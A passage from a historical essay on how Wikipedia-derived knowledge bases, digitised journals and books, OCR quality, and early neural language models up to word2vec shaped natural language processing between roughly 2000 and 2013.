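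They give the details in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014). They started with the 910,989 articles of November 2005 and dropped those that were very short, poorly linked or about particular dates, which left 171,332. The program then gives each word a weight for each article in which it occurs:

weight = (1 + log count) × log(n / d)

Here count is the number of times the word occurs in the article, n is the number of articles, and d is the number of articles that contain the word. A word gets a high weight if it occurs often in the article and appears in few others. The program scales each word's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and represents a longer text by the average of its words' weights.

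Averaging helps with words that have several meanings. The weights below are invented, but they illustrate this for a text that mentions a mouse and a screen.

| Article | "mouse" | "screen" | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse (rodent) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mouse (computing) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Window screen | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Computer monitor | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

"Mouse" alone gives the rodent article the highest weight, but adding "screen" moves both computing articles to the top. To measure how related two words are, the program multiplies their weights article by article and adds up the products. For "mouse" and "screen" this gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. For longer texts it also divides by the lengths of the two lists of weights.

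Gabrilovich and Markovitch compared the scores with human ratings of 353 pairs of nouns and of all 1,225 pairings of 50 short news stories. Different people's ratings correlated at about 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Method and source | Words | News stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best method using WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations | 0.35 | – |
| Roget's Thesaurus | 0.55 | – |
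| Latent semantic analysis, which finds patterns of words that occur together | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| WikiRelate, an earlier method using Wikipedia | 0.50 | – |
| Explicit semantic analysis, Open Directory (a web directory) | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Explicit semantic analysis, Wikipedia of November 2005 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Explicit semantic analysis, Wikipedia of March 2006 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On the word test, switching from the web directory to Wikipedia raised the score by about 0.10. Keeping Wikipedia but changing the method raised it by 0.25, because WikiRelate had matched words to article titles instead of using the full text. The second Wikipedia snapshot had 61% more text than the first, but scores rose by only 0.01, so by late 2005 the amount of Wikipedia text was no longer the method's main limit.

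Explicit semantic analysis may not have needed an encyclopedia for longer texts. In 2009 Maik Anderka and Benno Stein reported that it did about as well on the 50 news stories when they replaced Wikipedia's articles with newswire articles. Researchers already had plenty of newswire in 2000. They also had adequate machines, or nearly so, since preparing Wikipedia took about seven hours on a standard workstation and calculating the weights took less than one.

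Ponzetto and Strube (2007), in *Knowledge Derived from Wikipedia for Computing Semantic Relatedness*, found that Wikipedia also improved a program that learns which pronouns and other expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Lenat had used this kind of problem to argue for Cyc.

### From fact boxes to labelled sentences

Many Wikipedia articles have an infobox, a panel that lists basic facts under standard headings. The article on a city, for example, gives its country and population. Because city infoboxes share the same headings, a simple program can turn each line into a triple, a fact with three parts such as (London, country, United Kingdom). DBpedia, a project begun at universities in Berlin and Leipzig, had extracted about 103 million triples by late 2007, describing 1.95 million things.

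YAGO, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, was smaller and built more carefully. It combined Wikipedia's categories with WordNet, so an article in the category "American rock singers" yielded the fact that its subject was a singer. In 2007 it had about 5 million facts, and its builders estimated that 95% were correct. Freebase, which the company Metaweb opened to the public the same year, imported facts from Wikipedia and other databases and let users add and correct them. By 2008 it had over 125 million facts.

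Researchers could use these collections to avoid the cost of labelling examples by hand. To train a program to recognise sentences that give someone's birthplace, people would normally have to mark thousands of examples. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, used facts from Freebase instead. If Freebase lists London as Virginia Woolf's birthplace, the program finds every sentence that mentions both and treats it as an example of a birthplace sentence.

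Some of these labels are wrong. "Virginia Woolf was born in London" is correctly labelled as giving her birthplace, but "Virginia Woolf moved back to London in 1924" gets the same label because it contains the same two names. The method relies on the correctly labelled sentences having something in common, such as the words "was born in", while the wrongly labelled ones differ from each other. Mintz and colleagues therefore combined the clues from all the sentences about a pair, and gave the program random pairs as examples of unrelated names. It could then classify pairs that were missing from Freebase.

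"Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data" (2009) matched 1.8 million Freebase facts of 102 kinds against the text of Wikipedia to train a program to extract facts from text. The main hand-labelled collections for this task had fewer than 17,000 examples. The program found 10,000 new facts, of which 67.6% were correct. People would have to check them before most uses, but this was much faster than finding the facts themselves. The method could learn only kinds of fact that Freebase already listed in large numbers.

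### Reading the open web

Other programs tried to collect facts from any web page. In the early 2000s, Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built KnowItAll, which searched for phrases that tend to introduce examples. To find cities, it searched for "cities such as" and took the names that followed. It then checked each name by comparing search engine hit counts, for instance those for "the city of Paris" and "Paris". Its first major run produced over 50,000 facts. It was slow because each check required another query. Somebody also had to choose the kinds of fact in advance.

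Michele Banko, whose earlier experiments had used a billion words, led the work on KnowItAll's successor, TextRunner. It made one pass through 9 million saved pages and extracted any phrase that connected two things, without needing a list of relations to look for. In 2007 the group reported 7.8 million well-formed results and estimated from a sample that 80% were correct. On ten selected relations, TextRunner found about as many facts as KnowItAll, and 12% of them were wrong, compared with 18% of KnowItAll's. Only about a million of the 7.8 million results were concrete statements like "Tesla invented the coil transformer". The rest were vaguer, closer to "Einstein derived theory", and less useful for answering questions.

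NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner at Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the program Lenat had hoped for. Its builders gave it 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of most of them. It looked for phrases that occurred with the examples, used those phrases to find more examples, and repeated the process on text from 500 million web pages. After 67 days in 2010, it had collected 242,453 statements, about 74% of them correct.

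NELL gained about 2,700 correct facts a day, almost as many as Cyc had gained per person-year up to 2001. This comparison overstates NELL's advantage, since "Paris is a city" is much easier to extract than a rule about peanut butter. NELL also became less accurate as it ran. An estimated 90% of its new beliefs were correct in the first third of the run, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. NELL used the beliefs it accepted as examples for finding others, so its mistakes led to more mistakes. Banko and Brill had seen a similar decline when their program trained on its own labels.

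### Watson

On January 14, 2011, IBM's Watson beat two human champions at *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz whose clues are often indirect or contain puns. The project took almost four years, according to its leader (Ferrucci 2013). Watson had no web connection during play, so it could use only information stored on its own machines.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) lists encyclopedias, dictionaries, thesauri, news articles and literary works among Watson's sources. The team enlarged this collection with a program that found web pages related to each document, cut them into short passages and kept the most informative. Watson also used DBpedia, YAGO and WordNet.

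To answer a clue, Watson searches these sources and proposes several hundred candidate answers. A quick test reduces them to about 100. For each of those, Watson looks for supporting passages and applies more than 50 scoring methods, and a model trained on old clues combines the scores into a single level of confidence. If the confidence is too low, Watson doesn't press the buzzer.

The clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" shows why Watson needed several methods. Given the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", counting shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, but a method that analyses the sentence identifies Nixon as the man pardoned. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and Watson rejected Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

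The best evidence on how much the sources mattered comes from PIQUANT, an older IBM system that four people had developed over six years. The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and gave it text containing the answers to over 90% of the test clues. It answered 13% of those clues correctly. OpenEphyra, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon, scored below 15% with little adaptation. By 2008 IBM's new system answered more than half of all clues correctly. More tuning would have helped PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, but PIQUANT's text already contained most of the answers, so adding sources could not have closed much of the gap.

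Good sources were still necessary. Jennifer Chu-Carroll and James Fan of the IBM team found that about 95% of the answers in a sample of clues were titles of Wikipedia articles, so the titles were a convenient list of candidate answers. Wikipedia had less than 1% as many articles in January 2002 as in January 2010. A team starting in 2001 could have licensed other encyclopedias and newspapers, but DBpedia and YAGO did not exist yet, and there were far fewer web pages to add.

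Watson took two hours to answer a question on a single processor. Most of the work consists of separate checks that can run at the same time, so the team spread it over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between 3 and 5 seconds. The machine that played in 2011 had 2,880 cores and about 16 terabytes of memory. The memory alone would have cost $16 million at 2000 prices, compared with $480,000 in April 2010. ASCI White, the world's fastest computer in 2001, housed at a US weapons laboratory, had more processors than Watson but only 6 terabytes of memory.

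A slow version that could not compete on television would have needed far less hardware. But the team also used its machines for research, running more than 5,500 experiments in three years at an average of about 2,000 processor-hours each. The total was about 11 million processor-hours, or more than 1,200 years on one processor. Ferrucci and colleagues thought that without this capacity they would probably not even have conceived of many of the experiments. A group with PIQUANT's budget in 2001 would have lacked the means to find the method or run it.

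### Explicit facts after Wikipedia

Lenat was arguably right that programs needed people to write facts down for them, though he misjudged who would do it. Wikipedia's volunteers and Freebase's users recorded far more facts than Cyc's staff could have typed, and other programs used them. Watson needed dates of birth to reject Thoreau as an answer, and distant supervision depended on Freebase for its labels. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and later drew on Freebase for the fact panels beside its search results.

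The other reading is that online text made explicit facts mostly unnecessary. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. The *Jeopardy!* clues were too varied for a bigger database to raise that share much. In a sample of 20,000, a program that reliably recognised the most frequent Freebase relations could have helped with about a quarter at best. Explicit semantic analysis did well using Wikipedia's prose without the infoboxes. In 2016, when Cycorp was selling its system to businesses, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described coding rules by hand as old-fashioned.

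For common sense, the second reading is more convincing. Infoboxes don't record that people have to be awake to eat, so DBpedia and Freebase never supplied most of the common-sense knowledge that Cyc was meant to hold. Neural language models eventually learned much of it from ordinary text. By 2019, after extra training on similar puzzles, one of them correctly interpreted about 90% of a standard set of sentences like the one about the demonstrators. Lenat had been too pessimistic about how well statistical methods could handle such sentences, though nobody could have shown this with the statistical methods available in 1995.

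For names, dates and places, the first reading is more convincing, because a program can check a claim against an explicit record and a person can correct the record when it is wrong. Cyc's builders had left most such facts to reference books. The case for entering common sense by hand was also much stronger in 1984, before the web existed, than in 2005, when researchers could download an encyclopedia several times the size of Britannica.

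## Digitised journals and books, 2000 to 2011

Wikipedia's volunteers summarised published knowledge, but detailed scientific findings were in journals, and most writing from before the web was in books. In 2000 much of this text existed only on paper. Publishers were putting new journal issues online, but readers usually needed a subscription, which seldom allowed them to run a program over the articles. Anyone with a crawler and enough disks could copy web text, whereas the supply of scientific text was limited by how much had been digitised and by publishers' terms.

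### From paper to files

Physicists were early to put their papers online. In August 1991, Paul Ginsparg of Los Alamos National Laboratory started arXiv, a server for papers not yet published in a journal. He planned for about 100 papers a year. According to *Automating the Horae* (2016), he first meant to keep only the latest papers, because the files quickly filled expensive disks, but disks soon became cheap enough to keep everything. Ginsparg (2011) put the total after twenty years at about 700,000 papers, with 75,000 more arriving each year. By March 2026 the total had reached 2,980,812, according to *Monthly Submissions* (2026).

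Most authors send arXiv the files from which they typeset their papers, so a program can read the text without OCR. According to Scientific American's *With 1 Million Papers*, Ginsparg and Daniel Citron, a graduate student, searched 757,000 of the papers for shared seven-word phrases to see how often scientists reuse text. But arXiv was of little use for text mining in biology, which made up only about 1% of its papers even in 2021.

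Older journals had to be scanned page by page. JSTOR, a non-profit that began in 1995 with ten journals in economics and history, scans complete runs of journals and sells libraries access to them. By 2010 it covered more than 1,000 journals. Most of its articles still required a subscription, although in September 2011 it made nearly 500,000 of the oldest free to everyone.

In 2000, the US National Library of Medicine opened PubMed Central, a free archive of complete articles in medicine and biology. It held 1.3 million articles by 2009, according to *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text* (Cohen, Johnson and colleagues, 2010). *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* gives a later figure of over 3.3 million and reports that authors deposited many more manuscripts once the main US funder of medical research required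 it. *Is Biblioleaks Inevitable?* estimated in 2014 that the archive had only about 13% of the 23.6 million articles in PubMed, the library's index.

Google began scanning books in 2004, most of them from large libraries. By 2010 it had scanned over 15 million, roughly an eighth of its estimate of all editions ever published, and it later reported 20 million in *Ngram Viewer 2.0*. The first 15 million contained about two trillion words, as many as the web text used to train Google's largest language model of 2007.

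### Permission to mine

Free articles were not necessarily open to text mining, which means running programs over many documents to extract facts or patterns. *LINNAEUS*, a 2010 paper on software that recognises species names, reports that PubMed Central allowed unrestricted mining of only about a tenth of its articles, 105,106 up to the end of 2008. More than a quarter of those came from scans. *Database Citation in Full Text Biomedical Articles*, which describes another program, reports that 486,472 open articles could be downloaded in a well-structured format by June 2012, from a service that also offered 26 million abstracts.

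Paying for a journal did not guarantee that researchers could mine its papers by computer either. In 2006 Max Haeussler, a biology student, wrote a program to pick DNA sequences out of research papers and tried it on about 20,000 that his institution had paid to read. The publisher blocked his computer's address, according to a Nature article quoted in Durusau's *Trouble at the text mine* (2012). Haeussler returned to the project in 2009 and asked 26 publishers for permission. *Textmining Update* (2012) reports that 13 had not replied by March 2012 and that several others had taken two years or more. Elsevier eventually let him mine its papers for free, but it charged extra for a project that searched them for negative results, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trouble at the text mine*.

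Researchers needed permission because a program has to copy an article to analyse it. *Content Mining* quotes Ian Hargreaves, who reviewed British intellectual property law in 2011, on the consequences. British law had no exception for text mining, so researchers needed the consent of every copyright holder they could find, and publishers' contracts often restricted mining as well. According to Nature's *Elsevier Opens Its Papers To Textmining* (2014), some researchers rejected this arrangement, arguing that reading by computer should require no more permission than reading by a person.

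As a compromise, Nature's publisher promoted a text-mining format in 2006 that, according to a critic in *Nature's recent news article on text and data mining* (2014), jumbled each article's sentences to protect subscriptions. A program could still count words in such a file, but it could not work out what "this protein" referred to if the name was in the previous sentence of the original article.

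### Abstracts and full papers

Biomedical text mining therefore worked mainly on the abstracts in MEDLINE, the National Library of Medicine's database, which were free and uniform in format. The field's contests also depended on them. *Overview of the protein-protein interaction annotation extraction task of BioCreative II* describes a task in which programs had to recognise articles about interacting proteins from titles and abstracts alone, although the experts who recorded such interactions read the full papers. The organisers explained that full text was difficult to obtain and distribute.

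Blaschke and Valencia (2001), in *Can Bibliographic Pointers for Known Biological Data Be Found Automatically?*, tested how many of 851 known protein interactions a program could find stated in MEDLINE abstracts. Biologists had established these interactions by direct experiments. The program looked for sentence patterns such as a protein name, a verb like "binds" and another protein name. It found only 30% of the interactions.

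Blaschke and Valencia then examined 100 failures by hand. In 35 the abstract did not mention the interaction, and in 21 the sentence was too complicated for the program's patterns. In the other 44, the largest group, the program missed the protein names. A database might list "cyclin-dependent kinase inhibitor p27" where an author wrote "p27kip1", and a phrase like "A and B cyclins" refers to cyclin A without containing the name "cyclin A". If these proportions held for all the failures, using full papers perfectly would have raised the share found from 30% to about 55%, while recognising every name in the abstracts would have raised it to about 61%. In 2001 a list of protein names would have helped at least as much as access to full papers.

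Full text looked more valuable in *Textpresso* (Müller, Kenny and Sternberg, 2004), which describes a search engine for research on the small worm *C. elegans*, with a collection of 3,800 full papers. The engine labelled words by category, such as "gene" or "regulation", so that a biologist could search for any sentence about one gene regulating another. Searching full papers instead of abstracts raised recall, the share of relevant items found, from about 45% to 95%, but lowered precision, the share of results that are relevant, from 52.3% to 30.4%. At those rates, if there are 100 relevant items, a search of abstracts returns 45 of them along with about 41 irrelevant ones, and a search of full papers returns 95 along with about 217 irrelevant ones. The user finds about twice as many relevant items but has to read more than three times as many results.

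Full papers were hard to use partly because programmers had built their tools for abstracts. Cohen and colleagues ran several programs that recognise gene names on 97 complete articles, and nearly all did worse on the body than on the abstract. For one program, the share of its answers that were correct fell from 59% on abstracts to 35% on bodies. The body had longer sentences and almost three times as many parentheses per thousand words, filled with data and references to figures. However, a program that recognised mutations did equally well on both.

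The largest comparison came much later, when Westergaard, Stærfeldt and colleagues (2018) obtained about 15 million papers from Elsevier, Springer and PubMed Central for *A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles*. Their program scored each pair of names, such as a disease and a gene, by how often the two occurred in the same sentence, paragraph or article. They checked the scores against known associations. The figures below are the chance that a true pair gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

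| Association | MEDLINE abstracts | Full papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease and gene | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Protein and protein | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Protein and part of the cell | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Westergaard and colleagues call the improvements "not overwhelming". When they gave no credit for two names appearing in the same article, abstracts did slightly better than full papers on pairs of proteins. They regard their figures as a lower limit because converting the papers to plain text lost some quality, and because biologists may be more likely to record a fact that appears in an abstract.

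Repetition across papers reconciles these results with Textpresso's much larger gain. *Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization* reports that only 7% of the biological events that a program found in the body of a paper were also in its abstract, but 37% were in some abstract, often that of another paper. Someone collecting well-established facts can therefore find many of them in abstracts, but finding everything in a particular paper requires its full text. For some tasks, even free full text was hardly worth using. *Is searching full text more effective than searching abstracts?* recounts that the National Library of Medicine tried full text in a program that suggests subject headings, found a modest gain, and had no plans to adopt it.

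### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a more ambitious use for the medical literature. In 1986 he argued that two sets of articles could together imply a discovery that neither contained. His example was Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers contract painfully. Articles on the disease linked it to thick blood and to the clumping of platelets, the cells that form clots. Articles on fish oil reported that it reduced both. Hardly anyone had read the two sets together, and nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment.

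The method became known as literature-based discovery. If one group of articles connects A with B and another connects B with C, then a connection between A and C is worth testing. In a 1989 letter, Swanson cited a controlled trial with 32 Raynaud's patients, which suggested that fish oil might help them tolerate cold. The trial was too small to settle the medical question, but the hypothesis had been worth testing.

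A program needs machine-readable literature to search for such connections in general. MEDLINE was already online in 1986, and according to *A Bare Bones Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* (2005), Swanson found the link by chance while browsing it. Searching MEDLINE cost money until 1997, when the library made it free to everyone on the web as PubMed.

Yet a program would have needed little text to find this particular link. There were about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's disease and 1,000 on fish oil. At 250 words each, their abstracts would have come to 750,000 words, less than the Brown Corpus. Choosing among the candidate links is harder. If a disease has 100 linking terms and each leads to 1,000 other subjects, a program has up to 100,000 paths to rank, and nearly all of them are useless or already familiar to doctors.

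Later systems reproduced Swanson's result, but with help. *A Bare Bones Approach to Literature-Based Discovery* tested how the outcome depended on choices such as which common words to ignore and how to weight the others. *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) extracted statements such as "fish oil inhibits platelet aggregation", added background knowledge from databases, and recovered the hypothesis semi-automatically. The builders of both systems knew the answer in advance. Their results show that the literature contains the connection, but a doctor using such a system would also need to know how many false leads come with each good one. Swanson's idea worked by hand in 1986, so it was premature only as a plan for an automatic system. By 2013, access to abstracts was no longer the main obstacle.

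### Word counts from five million books

In December 2010 Google and researchers at Harvard released data from its scanned books. Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) selected 5,195,769 of the books for *Quantitative analysis of culture using millions of digitized books*. These contained over 500 billion words, 361 billion of them English. For each year, the release gave how many times each word or sequence of up to five words occurred. In 1861, for example, "slavery" occurred 21,460 times in 1,208 books.

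Michel and colleagues (2010) published counts of word sequences instead of the books' text because of copyright. In the paper's online supplement, they explain that frequency tables let them study the books without violating "fair use", the part of US law that permits some copying without consent. They left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times, so that nobody could easily use a rare phrase to identify its source. Google had applied the same threshold to its web counts in 2006.

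The counts were enough for the historical questions in the paper. Two of its authors told the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, who wrote about the release in Language Log's *Humanities research with the Google Books corpus*, that anyone could repeat the whole analysis on one laptop, since only the counting had needed more computing power. But Nunberg pointed out that Google had not released the text even of books that were out of copyright. Without the text, outsiders faced the same limits as with the web counts.

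The release also left out science journals. Michel and colleagues removed periodicals, partly because library catalogues often gave every volume of a journal the date of its first issue. Their filter, "Serial Killer", discarded 29.4% of the English volumes. The remaining books were an uneven sample of what people read, because the collection has one copy of each book regardless of how many readers it had, as Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) observe in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*.

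Outsiders who wanted complete texts could turn to HathiTrust, a library partnership that stores many of the scans. According to *Multi-level computational methods for interdisciplinary research in the HathiTrust Digital Library*, it had about 300,000 public-domain volumes in 2012 and 2.1 million in 2014. In those years, researchers could not obtain even summary data on its more recent books.

### Scans as training text

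OCR software makes mistakes, so scanned text is not always usable. Google estimated that its software got over 98% of words right in modern English books. If the errors were independent, about one in ten five-word sequences would contain one. OCR was less accurate on older books. Printers before the early 19th century used a long s that OCR often reads as f, so "same" becomes "fame". Michel and colleagues excluded books with poor OCR, using a program that estimated how probable each character was given those around it.

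The talkie project has measured how much such errors weaken a neural language model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They had to take all of this text from physical sources, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Their sample page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* contains "e^merald ^reen" in place of "emerald green".

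Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts and compared the results for a given amount of computation, averaged over 63 tests. A model trained on text from conventional OCR software reached only 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained on human transcriptions. Using simple rules to find and repair suspicious patterns of characters raised this to about 70%. Newer OCR systems built on neural networks are more accurate, but the researchers found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, which would ruin a model meant to know nothing after 1930.

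Levine and colleagues also trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The modern model did better on average, but the two were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions. They suspect that bad OCR and the different subjects of old texts explain the rest of the gap.

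Conventional software produced much of the OCR text available in the 2000s, so a scanned library of that time was probably much less useful as training data than its word count suggests. Cleaning rules recovered more than half of the loss, and programmers in 2000 already knew how to write them. Good text was therefore scarce partly because too few people were willing to clean it.

The 30% figure may not apply to those scans. Talkie's sources were all printed before 1931, and old newspapers with narrow columns and worn type are especially hard for OCR, whereas many of the pages scanned in the 2000s were cleaner and more recent. OCR errors may also have harmed the methods of the time less than they harm neural networks. Most misread words produce sequences that occur only once or twice. These take up space in an n-gram table, but pruning with a threshold of 40 occurrences removes nearly all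 of them. A neural network has no such filter, so training one uses computation on every garbled word.

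## Neural networks from three-week runs to graphics processors, 2003 to 2012

An n-gram program updates a few table entries for each word it reads. A neural network of the early 2000s needed millions of multiplications per word. Researchers who wanted to train one on a large corpus therefore ran out of processor time long before they ran out of text.

### Word vectors and a slow output

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) wanted a model that could handle sentences unlike any in its corpus. For example, a program that has read "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should give "A dog was running in a room" almost as high a probability. Counts of word sequences don't help with this, because the two sentences share only the word "in".

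Their network gives each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Words used in similar ways, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar vectors. Similar vectors lead to similar predictions, so training on a sentence about a cat also helps the network predict words in sentences about dogs.

To predict a word in news text, the network looks up the vectors of the previous five words and joins them into one list, x, of 500 numbers. A hidden layer of 60 units combines these numbers in 60 different ways. The network then calculates a score for every word in the vocabulary:

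y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

Here b, d, W, U and H are tables of adjustable numbers, and tanh is a function that squeezes each unit's result into the range from −1 to 1. The last step turns the scores into probabilities. Word i gets

P(i) = e^(yᵢ) / Σ e^(yⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Because of that sum, the network has to score every word to find the probability of one, whereas an n-gram model needs only a few look-ups. The news vocabulary had 17,964 words, and each score uses 500 inputs, 60 hidden units and a constant, so each word of text takes 17,964 × 561, or about 10 million, multiplications. (Another formula in the paper gives about 12 million.) The hidden layer needs only about 30,000, so the output layer accounts for 99.7% of the multiplications.

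### Three weeks on 40 processors

Bengio and colleagues got their best results by averaging the network's probabilities with those of a simple model of word triples. The table compares the perplexity of this combination with that of the best n-gram model they tried.

| Corpus | Training words | Best n-gram model | Network combined with triples | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown Corpus | 800,000 | 312 | 252 | 19% |
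| Associated Press news | 14 million | 117 | 109 | 7% |

On the Brown Corpus, the same network had a perplexity of 276 without the triples, so about two fifths of the improvement came from averaging. The network also made better use of context than n-gram models did. Using four previous words instead of two reduced one network's perplexity from 293 to 279 but hardly improved the n-gram models.

Training on the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors, for five passes through the corpus. Together the processors handled 70 million words in 1.8 million seconds, or roughly one word per second each. Each word required some 30 million multiplications, including both the forward calculation and the backward one that corrects the network. The processors ran at 1.2 billion cycles per second, so each did about one multiplication every 40 cycles.

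Bengio and colleagues remarked that access to memory limited the speed of training. For every word of text, the program had to fetch and change most of the network's parameters, and the processors spent much of their time waiting for them. The amount of memory was not a problem, since the largest network took up almost 100 megabytes, and that much memory cost about $100 in 2000.

At the same speed, five passes through a billion words would have taken about four years. Five passes through the 2 trillion words that Google used for its n-gram model in 2007 would have taken over 8,000 years.

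A reader in 2003 could reasonably have kept using n-grams. By Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, a 5% reduction in perplexity made no practical difference, and 7% was only slightly better. The advantage was much smaller on the larger corpus, which suggested that it might disappear with more text. This was weak evidence, because the corpora differed in more than size and the news network showed no sign of having reached its limit when training stopped. But checking would have taken months on a cluster, and anyone with 40 processors could have used them to count far more text instead.

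### Avoiding the sum over the vocabulary

When a network learns from a word of text, it raises the score of that word and lowers the scores of all the others. In *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Senécal and Bengio (2003) used a sample of words to estimate how to lower the other scores. The sample came from an n-gram model, which the program kept adjusting to keep it close to the network's predictions.

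Ordinary training on 800,000 words of the Brown Corpus took 113 days on one Pentium 4 processor. The sampling method reached the same perplexity in 26 hours, about 100 times faster. But the work was hard to divide among machines, because exchanging updates took up to 60% of the backward step's time. Even if sampling had sped up the news network as much, a single processor would still have needed more than a year and a half to train on a billion words.

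Sampling could also be unstable. In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2012) tried an earlier version that did not adjust the n-gram model, and the network got worse in nearly all their runs.

They describe two other workarounds. The first arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so that the network reaches a word through a series of choices between two branches. With a vocabulary of 17,964 words, the network makes about 14 choices instead of computing 17,964 scores. Accuracy depended heavily on the tree, and a good one was hard to find. The second has the network predict only the most frequent words and leaves the rest to an n-gram model. This saves time but gives up the benefit of word vectors for predicting rare words, whose counts are least reliable.

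Mnih and Teh instead trained their network to distinguish the actual next word from words drawn at random. With 25 random words for each real one, training on 930,000 words of the Penn Treebank took 1.5 hours instead of 21, and perplexity stayed at about 163. The speedup needed no new hardware, so the training method had accounted for part of the time neural language models took to train. Mnih and Teh reported in 2012 that n-gram models were still far more widely used, because neural models took weeks to train on corpora of moderate size.

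### Learning vectors from a billion words

Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*, did without probabilities altogether. Their network gives a single score to a stretch of 11 words. The program takes a real stretch x, replaces the middle word with a random one to make x′, and trains the network to reduce

max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′)),

where f is the score. This is zero once the real text scores at least 1 more than the altered text. Each step needs only two scores, however large the vocabulary is.

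They first trained on 631 million words of Wikipedia for about four weeks. They then added 221 million words of Reuters news, for a total of 852 million, and trained for another three weeks. Their main limit was computing speed. They lacked the computing time to try many settings, and thought that with computers ten times faster they would probably have found uses for ten times as much data.

Collobert and colleagues wanted to use the word vectors as a starting point for networks that learn from labelled text. Labelled corpora had at most about a million words, too few to learn good vectors for rare words. In a network trained only on labelled text, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "collation". Training on Wikipedia gave "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany" instead.

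The table gives the effect on four standard tasks. The first row shows the percentage of correct tags, and the others show F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

| Task | Labelled text only | With vectors from Wikipedia | With vectors from Wikipedia and Reuters | Leading conventional system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagging parts of speech | 96.37 | 97.10 | 97.20 | 97.24 |
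| Finding phrases | 90.33 | 93.65 | 93.63 | 94.29 |
| Finding names | 81.47 | 87.58 | 88.67 | 89.31 |
| Finding who did what to whom | 70.99 | 73.84 | 74.15 | 77.92 |

Unlabelled text helped on all four tasks, most of all in finding names. But conventional systems, which used clues that experts had designed by hand, still scored higher on every task. The network's advantage was that almost the same design came close to those scores each time, with very little linguistic knowledge built in.

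### Word2vec

Tomas Mikolov worked on recurrent networks, which feed the hidden layer's state back in along with the next word. In principle, this lets a network use words from any distance back. Training one such model on 320 million words took about eight weeks with a single processor.

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google looked for the way to learn good word vectors with the least computation. They compared designs by how many adjustable numbers a program must use for each word of text. In their formulas, N is the number of context words, D the length of a vector, H the number of hidden units and V the size of the vocabulary. The figures in the last column are for 8 context words, vectors of 300 numbers, 500 hidden units and a million-word vocabulary.

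| Design | Numbers used per word of text | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden layer, score for every word | N×D + N×D×H + H×V | 501 million |
| Hidden layer, tree-shaped output | N×D + N×D×H + H×log₂V | 1.2 million |
| No hidden layer, tree-shaped output | N×D + D×log₂V | 8,400 |

With a tree-shaped output, nearly all the remaining work is in the hidden layer. Removing that layer makes the example another 140 times cheaper.

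Mikolov and colleagues proposed two designs without a hidden layer, and their software for both became known as word2vec. The first averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the word in the middle. The second, Skip-gram, uses the middle word to predict the words around it. The researchers tested the vectors on analogies. Subtracting the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest" and adding the one for "small" should give a result closest to the vector for "smallest".

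Training a network with a hidden layer and vectors of 100 numbers on 6 billion words of news took 14 days on about 180 processor cores, and the network got 50.8% of the analogies right. Skip-gram, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, took two and a half days on about 125 cores, an eighth of the processor time, and got 65.6% right.

Scale explains only part of the advantage. Trained on the same 320 million words, with vectors of the same length, Skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning, such as those on capital cities. A network with a hidden layer answered 23% correctly, and the recurrent network 9%. Skip-gram was also simpler and needed less computation to learn its vectors.

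Mikolov and colleagues also showed why earlier groups might have seen little benefit from more text. With vectors of 50 numbers, increasing the corpus from 24 million to 783 million words raised accuracy on easier analogies from 13% to 23%. With vectors of 600 numbers, the same increase raised it from 24% to 50%. Most published vectors had only 50 to 100 numbers, so a group that added text without lengthening its vectors would have missed much of the benefit.

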